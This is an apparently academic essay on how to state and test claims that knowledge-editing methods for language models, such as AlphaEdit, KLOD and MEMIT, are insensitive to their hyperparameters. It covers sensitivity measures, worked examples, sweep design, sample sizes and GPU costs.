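Authors naturally sweep the settings they introduce, but users must also choose the inherited ones. The refinement sweep in *MetaKE* omits AlphaEdit's edited layers, null-space threshold and L2 coefficient. It also omits the weights on the refinement loss's three terms, all set to 1. The paper does test removing the term that protects locality. On GPT-J, this lowered CounterFact locality by 0.79 points and barely changed edit success.

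KLOD takes its learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and edited layer from the fine-tuning work of Yang and colleagues. It uses the same three loss settings on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but the search in that earlier work had already chosen a separate layer for each model.

SPHERE's defaults suggest that its best configuration depends on the editing method it is combined with. The suppression strength is 0.5 with AlphaEdit, which keeps half of the update along the main directions, and 0.8 with every other method, which keeps a fifth. The cumulative ratio is always 0.5, which the SPHERE paper describes as suppressing the top 50% of the main directions. In the paper's formula, however, the ratio is a share of the sum of the eigenvalues. A few large eigenvalues can make up half of that sum, so the same ratio can suppress very different numbers of directions in two models.

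Reusing the main edits in a sweep can also inflate the main results if the sweep is used to choose the default. At the default configuration, the scores in MetaKE's refinement sweep match its main ZsRE results to two decimal places on all three models, which strongly suggests that both used the same edits. The paper cites the sweep as its reason for choosing that default. Picking the best of seven configurations this way adds little to edit success, which varies by at most 0.31 points, but it matters more for the 0.47-point lead in locality on LLaMA3-8B. Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem by removing their 3,000 main edits from the ZsRE pool before drawing the 500 for selection.

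### The strongest conclusion each design supports

- **SPHERE:** Adding the projection to MEMIT helps at every tested pair of values on LLaMA3-8B after 3,000 edits. The paper also suggests that users tune both settings for their own baseline, which is sensible advice and hard to square with a claim that the values don't matter.
- **MetaKE:** On ZsRE, edit success and generalization stay within 0.4 points on each of three models when the refinement steps or rate change alone within the tested ranges. The default is a good starting point. It also improved every reported score when the researchers used it unchanged with MEMIT and another method, EMMET, on GPT-J.
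- **KLOD:** The threshold and the non-target weight control a trade-off between generalization and locality, which is what Jeong and colleagues claim. Their small held-out sweep also found a usable default, which gave the highest locality of any editing method they tested on both models and both data sets. The balance still differed by model. On CounterFact, generalization and locality were 47.37 and 44.75 on Llama3-8B, but 68.10 and 29.45 on Qwen2.5-7B.
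- **MO-IKE:** Once both penalties are present, their exact size has no large effect within a hundredfold range. The MO-IKE paper is more cautious than this and says that the precise impact of the weights on training "remains unexplored".
- **LyapLock:** The setting matters, and the user has to decide how much locality to give up for edit success.
- **DeltaEdit:** Users can't assume that raising the setting will help on a new model.

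## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Almost no result can refute a claim of robustness that gives no numbers. Ren and colleagues compared weight editing with a retrieval editor called SCR. They varied the number of facts SCR retrieves from one to ten and called its editing performance "consistently robust across all tested configurations". But with 100 stored facts, edit success was 80% when SCR retrieved one fact and 97% when it retrieved five. With 1,000 stored facts, it was 76% and 91%. Between three and ten retrieved facts, edit success varied by only two percentage points with the smaller store and five with the larger, so a claim limited to that range would have been fair.

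### What the sentence has to contain

A testable claim names the settings and their range, the models and the editing task, and the scores. It also fixes a tolerance, which is the largest loss of score that still counts as no meaningful change, and a minimum acceptable score. For AlphaEdit's L2 coefficient, which Ren and colleagues set to 1 and to 10, such a claim could read:

> On each of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, every L2 coefficient from 1 to 10 gives an edit success on single ZsRE edits that is at least 60% and within 5 points of the best in that range. The null-space threshold is fixed at 0.02, and all settings shared with MEMIT keep MEMIT's values.

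One score of 59%, or one that is six points below the best, would refute it.

Writing "near the default" instead of the numbers would leave room for argument about what the default is. AlphaEdit's published formula has an L2 coefficient of 1, but *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 10. The claim should also give numbers for the settings that are held fixed, since these can differ from the published ones too. This experiment uses a threshold of 0.02, which is twice the value in the original AlphaEdit paper.

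The author should justify the range in writing before the sweep, because anyone who has seen the results can trim the range until they look flat. One good reason for choosing a range is that published configurations span it. Another is that, across it, a layer goes from achieving nearly all of the intended change to achieving very little. As with KLOD's probability threshold, the ratio of the highest value to the lowest can be a poor guide to how wide the range is. Liu and colleagues' method, GEDIT, shields the main directions of a layer's keys from edits, and a threshold sets how much of the keys' variance those directions must cover. On GPT-J with CounterFact, edit success was about ten points higher at a threshold of 0.90 than at 0.85 or 0.95. The highest of these values is only 1.12 times the lowest, but going from lowest to highest cuts the variance left open to edits to a third, from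 15% to 5%.

"Sequential editing" is too vague without the number of edits and the batch size. In the GEDIT experiments, AlphaEdit scored zero on LLaMA3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time, but did much better when the same number of edits were made in larger batches.

The claim should also state how the tester computes each score. Ren and colleagues let the edited model write its answer freely and had another language model judge whether it matched the reference, a procedure that agreed with human judges in 96% of 250 cases. They also judged locality against reference answers, so even the unedited Llama-3.1 scored only 14.26 on ZsRE. Compared with that score, AlphaEdit's 8.38 after the full sequence of edits looks like a moderate loss. In a separate token-level check, however, AlphaEdit preserved the original answer exactly for 20.68% of unrelated prompts after single edits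 and for 1.31% after sequential ones. After sequential edits, AlphaEdit would therefore meet a minimum locality of 8% under the first scoring rule but not under the second.

A sensible tolerance is smaller than the method's claimed advantage, since a permitted change of setting could otherwise erase it. The tolerance also has to be larger than the noise. In the main experiments of Ren and colleagues, which used the EasyEdit library, AlphaEdit's sequential edit success on Llama-3.1 was 69.49 on ZsRE and 30.51 on Wikidata facts. In their L2 experiment, which used the original AlphaEdit code, the better coefficient gave 66.72 and 19.79. The two sets of runs may differ in settings as well as code, but a tolerance of one point would mean little until the gaps of about three and eleven points are explained. If the noise exceeds the claimed advantage, the experiment is too small to support the claim.

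The minimum score depends on what the user could do instead. Llama-3.1 gave the new answer to 2.70% of the ZsRE prompts before any editing, so a method could beat the unedited model and still score very low. SCR reached 84.40% on the same edits without changing any weights. A user who can tolerate SCR's slower retrieval might want a minimum near that figure, while one who can't might accept 60%.

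### Five ways to measure sensitivity

After specifying the parts of the claim, the tester needs a number to compare with the tolerance. Four of the five candidates are simple. The fifth comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) proposed it for comparing algorithms across several environments, the simulated tasks a program learns in. To apply it to knowledge editing, the tester can treat each edited model as an environment.

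| Measure | Definition | Claim it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Highest minus lowest score in the range, on one model | Scores are flat |
| Share within tolerance | Fraction of configurations whose score is within the tolerance of the best | Most choices are safe |
| Worst score | Lowest score in the range | No value causes collapse |
| Transfer loss | A model's best score minus its score with the configuration tuned on another model | Tuned values carry over |
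| Adkins sensitivity | Mean score when each model gets its own best configuration, minus the mean score of the best single configuration | One configuration suits every model |

Writing s(m, h) for the score of configuration h on model m, and M for the number of models, the last measure is

sensitivity = (1/M) Σₘ maxₕ s(m, h) − maxₕ (1/M) Σₘ s(m, h)

These measures can disagree. Suppose one of a method's ten configurations scores 90 on every model and the other nine score zero. The method's Adkins sensitivity is zero because the same configuration is best on every model, but its spread is 90 points. A small spread, however, guarantees a low Adkins sensitivity. If the spread is at most three points on every model, any shared configuration scores within three points of the best on each, so the Adkins sensitivity is at most three. Flat scores therefore imply that a configuration transfers between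 the tested models.

The share of configurations within tolerance depends on how the tester picks them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that draws configurations at random and measures how much performance changes. In such a procedure, 11% of draws fall below 2 if the tester samples L2 evenly between 1 and 10, but 30% do if the tester samples its logarithm evenly. The same method could have a different share under each sampling rule, so the share means little unless the rule is reported with it.

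Variance has a similar weakness. If one of two values lowers the score by 20 points, the variance of the scores is 100. If one of twenty values lowers it by 20 points and the rest are equally good, the variance is only 19, though the spread is still 20 points. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which studies how to attribute performance to individual settings, gives an example where a setting's variance-based score shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of its range. An author could therefore make a setting look harmless by adding values that all work to the sweep.

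Many users never tune, so they care about how far the default falls short of the best configuration. *On the Tunability of Random Survival Forests Model for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) calls this gap tunability and computes it separately for each data set. The gap is zero when the default is the best configuration, however much scores vary among the other configurations. If the default lies in the tested range, this gap averaged over models is at least as large as the Adkins sensitivity, because the default is one of the configurations the models could share.

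### When a better score comes with more tuning

Adkins and colleagues tested their measure on PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and six variants that normalize some of its inputs or training signals. Some of those variants had a reputation for making tuning easier. The team tried five values for each of four settings, which makes 625 configurations, and ran every configuration 200 times in each of five simulated movement tasks. Across the seven algorithms, that came to over 4.3 million runs.

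None of the six PPO variants both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. Three of them normalize the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the program's usual behaviour. These three scored higher than standard PPO when tuned for each environment, but they were also more sensitive.

The score of the best single configuration equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it falls when sensitivity rises by more than the tuned score. This happened with two of the three variants, so their best single configurations must have done worse than plain PPO's. Those variants would help someone who tunes for every environment but hurt someone who needs one configuration for all of them. The third variant raised the tuned score by more than the sensitivity, so it would help both users. An editing paper that tunes its method on each model could report a higher tuned score without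 noticing that the best single configuration had become worse.

A second measure, effective dimensionality, is the smallest number of settings that a user must retune per environment, starting from the best single configuration, to reach 95% of the fully tuned mean. Two methods can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single setting retuned and the other needs a dozen. For plain PPO, the most useful setting to retune first was the one that balances short-term against long-term estimates of reward. For one of the advantage variants, it was a learning rate, and more settings needed retuning.

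Choosing a layer for each model and keeping every other setting fixed, as some editing papers do, implies an effective dimensionality of at most one. Retuning the other settings as well would test this claim, which fails if the mean score rises by more than about 5%.

Adkins and colleagues warn that adding easy environments, where every configuration does well, can make an algorithm look less sensitive. In the formula, such an environment adds the same amount to both means, so it contributes nothing to the difference but increases the number of environments to divide by. Adding three easy environments to three informative ones halves the sensitivity. Single CounterFact edits with ROME, which succeed at almost every layer of GPT-J, would be an easy environment for a claim about layers.

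### AlphaEdit with an L2 coefficient of 1 or 10

The experiment by Ren and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. The table gives edit success in percent for single ZsRE edits.

| Model | L2 = 1 | L2 = 10 | Better value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 39.82 | 51.19 | 51.19 |
| Llama-3.1 | 86.55 | 64.95 | 86.55 |
| Mistral | 23.83 | 47.50 | 47.50 |
| Mean | 50.07 | 54.55 | 61.75 |

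The example claim fails on all three models because the two values differ by 11 to 24 points. With L2 tuned for each model, the mean is 61.75. The best fixed value, 10, gives 54.55, so the Adkins sensitivity is 7.20 points. The fixed value reaches 88% of the tuned mean, which is below the 95% mark, so L2 counts as a setting that needs retuning.

The average loss of 7.20 points comes entirely from Llama-3.1. Llama-2 and Mistral both do better with 10, so they lose nothing when all three models share that setting, while Llama-3.1 loses 21.60 points. The average also depends heavily on which models are included. It is zero without Llama-3.1, 5.69 without Mistral, and 10.80 without Llama-2. When Adkins and colleagues left out each of their environments in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO, but three language models are too few for that kind of stability.

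Losses are larger when a setting is transferred between models. A user who tunes on Llama-3.1 picks 1 and loses 23.67 points by using that value on Mistral. Tuning on Mistral and moving to Llama-3.1 loses 21.60. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), in reinforcement learning, and *PMO-Dock* (2026), in the design of drug-like molecules, choose the configuration on all the other tasks together. Here, that means tuning on two models and testing on the third. Tuning on the two Llama models gives 1, which loses 23.67 points on Mistral. Tuning on Llama-2 and Mistral gives 10, which loses 21.60 on Llama-3.1. Tuning on Llama-3.1 and Mistral also gives 10, which is the best value for Llama-2 and so loses nothing. The average loss is 15.09 points, about twice the Adkins sensitivity.

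The leave-one-out average can never be smaller than the Adkins sensitivity. A configuration chosen without Mistral does at least as well on the other models together as the best shared configuration. If it also scored higher on Mistral, it would have a higher overall mean than the best shared configuration, which is impossible. The Adkins measure gives the loss for someone who has already tested every model. Anyone moving to an untested model should expect to lose at least as much, and the leave-one-out average is the better estimate for them.

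The 7.20 is in raw percentage points, whereas Adkins and colleagues rescale each environment so that the 5th percentile of all its results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. This is necessary because their environments have very different score scales. Tuned PPO scored about 2,312 in one and 33 in another. Edit success doesn't need rescaling because it already runs from 0 to 100 on every model. Raw points are also more informative here. With only two results per model, rescaling from lowest to highest would turn each pair into 0 and 1, and the sensitivity would be one third whether the values differed by 20 points or by 0.2.

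The best shared coefficient is different for the Wikidata facts. Single edits to Mistral succeeded 11.21% of the time with a coefficient of 1 and 24.67% with 10, but the average success rate over the three models is 43.78% with 1 and 41.69% with 10. The best shared value is therefore 1, and the sensitivity is 4.59 points. A claim that one value suits all three models would also have to specify the dataset.

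### Why the order reverses in sequential editing

On Llama-3.1, a coefficient of 1 beats 10 in single editing but loses by 37.20 to 66.72 in sequential editing. The size of the updates offers a plausible explanation. For a first edit, AlphaEdit's formula gives a weight change of size

‖Δ‖ = ‖r‖ p / (p² + L2)

where r is the intended change in the layer's output and p is the length of the projected key. Whatever p is, this size can't exceed ‖r‖ / (2√L2), so going from 1 to 10 cuts the largest possible update by a factor of about 3.2. If p² is 10, the actual update shrinks by 45%.

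In single editing, a large update only has to work for one fact, and edit success does not measure any harm to other prompts. In sequential editing, each update also shifts the outputs for previously edited facts. Smaller updates make each edit weaker but disturb the other edited facts less.

Ren and colleagues don't report update sizes for the two coefficients, but their locality scores fit this account. The unedited Llama-3.1 scores 14.26 on ZsRE. After single edits, locality is 10.99 with a coefficient of 1 and 12.18 with a coefficient of 10. After the full sequence, it is 5.23 and 9.61. The weaker penalty lowers locality more in both cases, and the gap widens as edits accumulate.

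*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more support. It derives worst-case limits on how fast the edited weights can grow. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, such as the original MEMIT, and logarithmically for methods that take them into account, such as AlphaEdit. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, both methods failed after about 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits, yet batch editing still worked with 10,000. The number of new facts therefore can't explain the failure by itself, which suggests that the way successive updates add up is a cause.

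### Uniform failure passes without a minimum score

In sequential editing, Llama-2 collapses at both coefficients, so its spread is zero, which perfectly satisfies a claim of flatness. Mistral scored 0.15 and 0.00. The next table shows how each measure on ZsRE changes from single to sequential editing.

| Measure | Single | Sequential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean with L2 tuned per model | 61.75 | 22.29 |
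| Mean with the best shared L2 | 54.55 | 22.24 |
| Adkins sensitivity | 7.20 | 0.05 |
| Spread on Llama-2 | 11.37 | 0.00 |
| Spread on Llama-3.1 | 21.60 | 29.52 |
| Spread on Mistral | 23.67 | 0.15 |
| Results within 5 points of the model's best | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Worst score | 23.83 | 0.00 |
| Results within 5 points of the best and at least 60% | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

AlphaEdit is now almost perfectly insensitive according to the Adkins sensitivity, even though it no longer works on two of the three models and is more sensitive than before on the third. The share within tolerance also improves. Only the worst score and the last row, which applies the 60% minimum, do not count the collapse in the method's favour.

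Hopeless tasks dilute the Adkins measure just as easy ones do. Treating the three single-editing results and the three sequential ones as six tasks lowers the sensitivity from 7.20 to 3.63 points. Transfer loss also becomes unreliable when the value is tuned on a model that has collapsed. Mistral's "best" sequential value is 1 because it scored 0.15 rather than 0.00, and moving that value to Llama-3.1 would lose 29.52 points.

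The problem can also arise within one model. *BetaEdit* (2026), which extends AlphaEdit, adds a penalty on changes to existing knowledge that the null-space projection fails to prevent. In a run of 5,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3, edit success and locality were both near zero with a penalty of either 0 or 10. A sweep that stopped at 10 would have shown little change in either score. Larger penalties improved both, but at 10,000 edit success fell while locality stayed high.

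The minimum therefore has to be applied before variation is measured. If no value in the range reaches it on some model, the claim has failed for that model, and including the model in an average would make the method look more stable. Leaving out configurations that break down during a run would have the same effect. Adkins and colleagues excluded configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs. This makes little difference to a measure that uses only the best scores, but those runs matter most for testing a claim that no value in the range causes collapse.

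### What two values can establish

Testing two values of one setting gives a lower bound on how much scores vary, because testing more values or varying a second setting cannot narrow the spread or raise the worst score. AlphaEdit's single-edit success on Mistral therefore varies by at least 23.67 points as L2 ranges from 1 to 10.

The Adkins measure has no such guarantee, because a new value can raise either of its two means. Suppose an L2 of 3 scored 50, 84 and 46 on the three models, for a mean of 60. The tuned mean would stay at 61.75, and the sensitivity would drop from 7.20 to 1.75. Suppose instead that an L2 of 0.3 scored 95 on Llama-3.1 and did badly on the other two. The tuned mean would rise to 64.56, the best shared value would stay the same, and the sensitivity would rise to about 10.

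Supporting a claim of insensitivity takes far more runs than refuting one. Patterson and colleagues say it requires testing a wide range with many intermediate values, possibly in several environments. They also advise extending the range whenever the best value lies at its edge. When only two values are tested, the best one is always at an edge. In this experiment, following their advice would mean extending the range below 1 for Llama-3.1 and above 10 for Llama-2 and Mistral.

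## Designing and running the sweep

Once the claim is in writing, a tester can run the sweep in six steps:

1. Reserve separate edits for tuning and for the final test.
2. Run the default several times with the edits in different orders, to measure the noise.
3. Vary one setting at a time over a wide range, to find where scores fall.
4. Draw complete configurations at random from the claimed range and run them.
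5. Test whether each configuration stays within the tolerance.
6. Rerun the default and the weakest configurations on the test edits.

The examples below use AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B with 500 sequential edits in batches of 100. They fix the edited layers at 4–8 because searching over layers is a separate experiment.

### Choosing the ranges

Ranges should start from the values in papers and code, since users copy those. These values can differ widely between models. The EasyEdit configurations that Jeong and colleagues used set AlphaEdit's weight decay to 0.5 and its norm clamp to 0.75 on Llama3-8B, but to 0.001 and 4 on Qwen2.5-7B. A claim that either setting hardly matters should rest on a sweep that covers at least that range.

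The single-setting sweeps should go well beyond the claimed range, so that readers can see how close that range is to the values where editing fails. The table lists suggested values for a first pass.

| Setting | Default | Also published | Values to add | Natural limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 coefficient | 1 | 10 | 0.1, 10, 100, 1,000 | At zero, the matrix has no inverse |
| Null-space threshold | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002, 0.002, 0.2, 2 | All directions count as unused, or none do |
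| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.5, 2 | The first step already exceeds the clamp |
| Weight decay | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0, 0.001, 0.02, 10 | Zero |
| Norm clamp | 0.75 | 4 | 0.15, 0.3, 1.75, 4 | The search never reaches the clamp |
| KL weight | 0.0625 | 0.008 to 0.5 | 0.001, 0.008, 0.5, 4 | Zero |
| Steps | 25 | 20 | 3, 6, 12, 50 | The search stops early anyway |

The nonzero values rise by roughly constant factors, so they are roughly evenly spaced on a log scale. Five linearly spaced weight decays from 0.001 to 0.5 would put four above 0.1 and leave most of the published span untested.

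If a score has not fallen by the end of a list of values, the tester should keep multiplying or dividing the setting until the score falls or the setting reaches its natural limit. Locality may fall at one end and edit success at the other, so the tester should track every score in the claim. If a score drops sharply between two neighbouring values, the tester should try more values between them. Patterson and colleagues warn that an algorithm can look sensitive only because the tester tried too few values near the peak.

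A quick check can also show whether a sweep's ranges are too narrow. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) counted the configurations with at least one setting within 5% of a range's edge. If these are more common among the best tenth of configurations than among the rest, better values probably lie outside the ranges. The median excess across the paper's algorithms was 0.1 percentage points, and the largest was 4.8. This check finds ranges that cut off the best scores, but it doesn't locate the values where a method starts to fail.

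If the results show that the claimed range is too wide, the tester has to narrow it and test the new range on newly sampled random configurations, because the tester used the old ones to choose that range.

### What single-setting sweeps miss

With five settings at five values each, a one-at-a-time sweep needs 21 runs, one with every setting at its default and four for the other values of each setting. A full grid needs 5⁵, or 3,125. One-at-a-time sweeps are good at finding the edges of a range and settings that have no effect. According to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, they are also the most popular design among modellers.

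The weakness of a one-at-a-time sweep is that it never changes two settings together. If every range is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with the default at zero, all the runs lie on the axes, inside the largest ball that fits in the cube of possible configurations. That ball fills 16% of the cube with five settings and 0.25% with ten, which matches the conclusion in Saltelli (2016) that one-at-a-time analysis of ten factors leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored.

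The unexplored volume would be harmless if each setting acted independently of the others. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) says that a user could then tune each setting individually, but the paper calls this case hypothetical. AlphaEdit's clamp and L2 coefficient show how badly the assumption can fail. Suppose that an edit succeeds once the hidden state has moved by 0.3 of its own length, that the search always pushes the target shift up to the clamp, and that ‖Pk‖² is 10. The hidden state then moves by the clamp times 10 / (10 + L2):

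| Clamp | L2 = 1 | L2 = 4 | L2 = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.68, succeeds | 0.54, succeeds | 0.38, succeeds |
| 0.55 | 0.50, succeeds | 0.39, succeeds | 0.28, fails |
| 0.40 | 0.36, succeeds | 0.29, fails | 0.20, fails |

The default is at the top left. A sweep of L2 alone covers the top row, and a sweep of the clamp alone covers the left column. The edit succeeds everywhere in both. If all edits behaved this way, both plots would be flat at 100%, but changing both settings together to reach the bottom right corner would reduce edit success to zero.

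*ExaTune* (2026) defines the strength of such an interaction as the share of the variance in scores that two settings explain jointly, minus the shares that each explains alone. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the clamp and L2 jointly explain all the variance in this table and each explains a third alone, so their interaction strength is one third. A positive value means that the best choice for one setting may depend on the other. With only one run per cell, the measure also counts noise as interaction, so a tester has to repeat some cells.

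Real sweeps also contain failures that depend on a combination of settings. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), only a few combinations of several settings produced very high errors, and the individual settings had very small importance scores. *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* (2022) constructs an example in which two settings each have the same distribution among good configurations as among all configurations. Each setting looks irrelevant by itself, although the result depends on how the two combine.

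### Which settings to vary together

Screening is meant to leave a short list of influential settings, and there is good evidence that such lists are usually short. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies (programs that choose actions) using ten reinforcement-learning and imitation-learning algorithms on 114 recorded data sets. They tried 200 configurations for most combinations of algorithm and data set. For each combination, they computed the rank correlation between each setting and the score, took its absolute value, and divided it by the sum of the absolute values for all settings.

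Most algorithms depended mainly on one to three settings, but often on different ones in different environments. VQ-BeT, an imitation method with twelve tuned settings, is typical. Its top three settings in each environment together had a median share of 74.5%. Learning rate mattered most overall, but the action horizon mattered most on four data sets. In the Atari games, however, learning rate mattered most for every algorithm.

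Even if none of the twelve settings had any effect, the three largest correlations would make up about half the total by chance. The 74.5% is therefore less striking than it seems beside the researchers' baseline of 25%, which is the share three settings would have if all twelve correlations were equal. Chance may also explain some of the changes in which setting ranks first. Still, *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) had found the same pattern by another method. Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven settings of small neural networks on eight image data sets and found that between one and four settings mattered on each. Learning rate always mattered, but the other settings that mattered varied by data set.

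Screening by rank correlation can also miss a setting that works well in the middle of its range and badly at both ends, because its correlation with performance can be near zero. MEMIT's covariance weight λ has a peak of this kind.

A tester should be cautious about dropping settings, because one that seems to have little effect on ZsRE may matter on CounterFact, as KLOD's non-target weight did for locality. The joint stage should include every setting that changed a score during screening, plus any that the method's formulas tie to another setting. It can also include settings whose effect is uncertain, because random sampling doesn't require more runs for each added setting.

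### Grids, random draws and space-filling designs

A grid wastes most of its runs when only a few settings matter, because it repeats the same few values of those settings. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 runs over six settings. A grid can try only about two values of each setting, while random sampling tries 60 values of each. In Bergstra and Bengio's neural-network experiments, random searches with eight configurations matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 configurations.

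Random draws can leave gaps, which space-filling designs are meant to prevent. A Latin hypercube with 60 runs divides each setting's range into 60 intervals and uses each interval once. Low-discrepancy sequences, such as Sobol and Hammersley, spread points evenly over several settings at once.

Researchers disagree about how much these designs help. In Bergstra and Bengio's simulated searches for a target that filled 1% of the space, Sobol points beat random ones by a few percentage points, and Latin hypercubes were no better than random. *Critical Hyper-Parameters* (Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues, 2017) reports that Latin hypercubes and a scrambled Hammersley design both beat random sampling at every budget when tuning language models. Latin hypercubes were the better of the two with fewer than 11 runs, and Hammersley with more. The paper calls Sobol a risky choice. The review *Hyperparameter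 Optimization* (2021) concludes that neither Latin hypercubes nor Sobol points seem to do significantly better than independent draws.

All these comparisons measure how quickly a design finds a good configuration, but a robustness test must estimate how common bad ones are. Independent random draws have an advantage here because they make confidence simple to calculate. They are also easy to extend, whereas a Hammersley design fixes the number of runs in advance because each point's position depends on the total.

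Bergstra and Bengio add that a tester can ignore failed trials when the draws are independent. This is safe if a trial failed because a machine broke down. If the configuration itself caused the crash, for example by producing infinite values, the tester has to count the run as a failure of the method.

### How many configurations are enough

Suppose a fraction v of the claimed range fails. One random configuration passes with probability 1 − v, and n independent ones all pass with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. If v is 5% and n is 59, that probability is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if 59 random configurations all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the range fails. To show with the same confidence that less than 10% fails, 29 passes out of 29 are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%.

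| To show, with 95% confidence, that less than this share fails | Runs if none may fail | Runs if one may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose the row and column before starting. Adding 34 runs after seeing one failure in the first 59 gives the claim a second chance to pass. The calculation also assumes that earlier scores don't influence later draws, which rules out adaptive search. The tester has to report the sampling rule because the share depends on it.

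These numbers limit how much of the range fails and leave open how badly it fails. Imagine that editing collapses to zero whenever three particular settings are all in the top fifth of their ranges. That corner is 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the range, and 59 random configurations miss it 62% of the time. The tester would then truthfully report that less than 5% of the range fails, and could also report a lowest score of 85 for a method that sometimes scores zero. (The lowest observed score has a bias of its own, which the next section covers.)

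### Telling noise from sensitivity

With 500 edits and a success rate of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. If two configurations each had their own 500 edits, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points.

Testing every configuration on the same edits reduces the sampling error in comparisons between them. Suppose the default makes 450 of 500 edits and another configuration makes 445, failing on ten that the default made and succeeding on five that it missed. The success rate falls by one percentage point. Because only 15 edits had different outcomes, the standard error of that difference is √15 / 500, or about 0.8 percentage points.

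Edit order adds a different kind of noise because it determines which edits share a batch and which come last. The tester should run several orders, with a different random seed for each, and use the same orders for every configuration. Averaging over more orders reduces this noise, but not the error from the choice of these 500 edits, which can only be reduced by testing more edits.

Noise between runs can vary a lot between data sets. Across the three training seeds that Jeong and colleagues used for KLOD, the standard deviation of locality was 1.98 points on CounterFact, six times the figure for ZsRE. Near the point of collapse, some edit orders may fail while others succeed. The tester should then report every run separately, because an average would hide the failures.

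Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of their 731 combinations of algorithm and data set. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. These results suggest that a tester should run every configuration once before repeating any, and then repeat those close to the tolerance.

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two configurations perform alike. Suppose a test uses only 50 edits, and the default succeeds on 45 and the alternative on 44. The alternative fails on two edits where the default succeeded and succeeds on one where it failed. Its success rate is two percentage points lower, with a 90% confidence interval for the loss of −3.7 to 7.7 points. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, but the data would also be consistent with a loss of seven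 points.

An equivalence test rejects a claim of robustness unless the data support it. The configuration passes only if the whole 90% interval lies within the tolerance on both sides, which is the same as passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a tolerance of five points, the 50-edit comparison fails, but the 500-edit comparison passes because its interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3. If the claim rules out only losses, only the upper end of the interval must be below the tolerance.

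These intervals treat edits as independent. If the edits were applied in several orders, the tester can average each edit's result over the orders before comparing configurations, then add the run-to-run variance from the repeated default runs. If the same orders affect all configurations alike, this makes the interval a little too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

Passing all 59 equivalence tests takes more precision than passing one. If every configuration matched the default and each test had a 95% chance of passing, all 59 would pass only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance that all pass, the tolerance has to be about 4.6 standard errors, so a tolerance of five points requires a standard error of 1.1 points or less. A sample of 500 edits is enough if at most about 6% of them change their result between configurations. If a fifth of them do, the tester needs around 1,650 edits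 or a wider tolerance.

Comparing settings with the default also avoids what Patterson and colleagues call maximization bias, where luck inflates the best of many scores, as it does in a layer search. If the claim refers to the best configuration in the range, the tester should rerun that configuration on fresh edits before measuring how much worse the others score.

Those edits have to come from the reserved test set, which should not be used to choose a default, a range or a tolerance. The noise runs, the screen and the random configurations can all share the tuning edits. It is best to split the data by subject, so that two facts about the Space Needle, for example, are always in the same set.

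### What the sweep costs

Gupta and colleagues timed AlphaEdit at 9.4 seconds per edit on Llama3-8B, so 500 edits take 78 minutes. If scoring takes 12 minutes, one run takes an hour and a half on one GPU. The table estimates the GPU time for a full plan and a reduced one at that rate.

| Stage | Full plan | Reduced plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default in different orders | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Seven settings, one at a time | 28 runs: four new values each | 14 runs: lowest and highest only |
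| Widening ranges that are still flat | 12 runs | None |
| Random configurations | 177 runs: 59 in three orders | 29 runs: 29 in one order |
| Default and weakest configurations on test edits | 18 runs: six in three orders | 4 runs: four in one order |
| Total | 240 runs, 360 GPU-hours | 50 runs, 75 GPU-hours |

The full plan takes 15 days on one GPU or just under four days on four. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it costs $720. A full grid of five settings at five values, in a single order, would take 195 days on one GPU. These figures exclude the time to collect the old keys, which is only done once because a new null-space threshold only changes which directions AlphaEdit keeps. They also exclude general-ability benchmarks. If those take an hour per edited model, running them in the last stage of the full plan adds 18 hours.

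The same design takes much less time with a faster editing method. Jeong and colleagues measured 0.55 seconds per ZsRE edit for KLOD on Llama3-8B, compared with 8.46 seconds for ROME. With KLOD, 240 runs of 500 edits would take about 66 hours, most of it spent on scoring.

Refuting a false claim also rarely requires the full sweep. If a fifth of the range fails, the first failing configuration turns up after five draws on average, and the tester can stop as soon as a repeat confirms it. A test of AlphaEdit may well end early if the claimed range includes L2 coefficients from 1 to 10, given how much the coefficient affected sequential scores on Llama-3.1.

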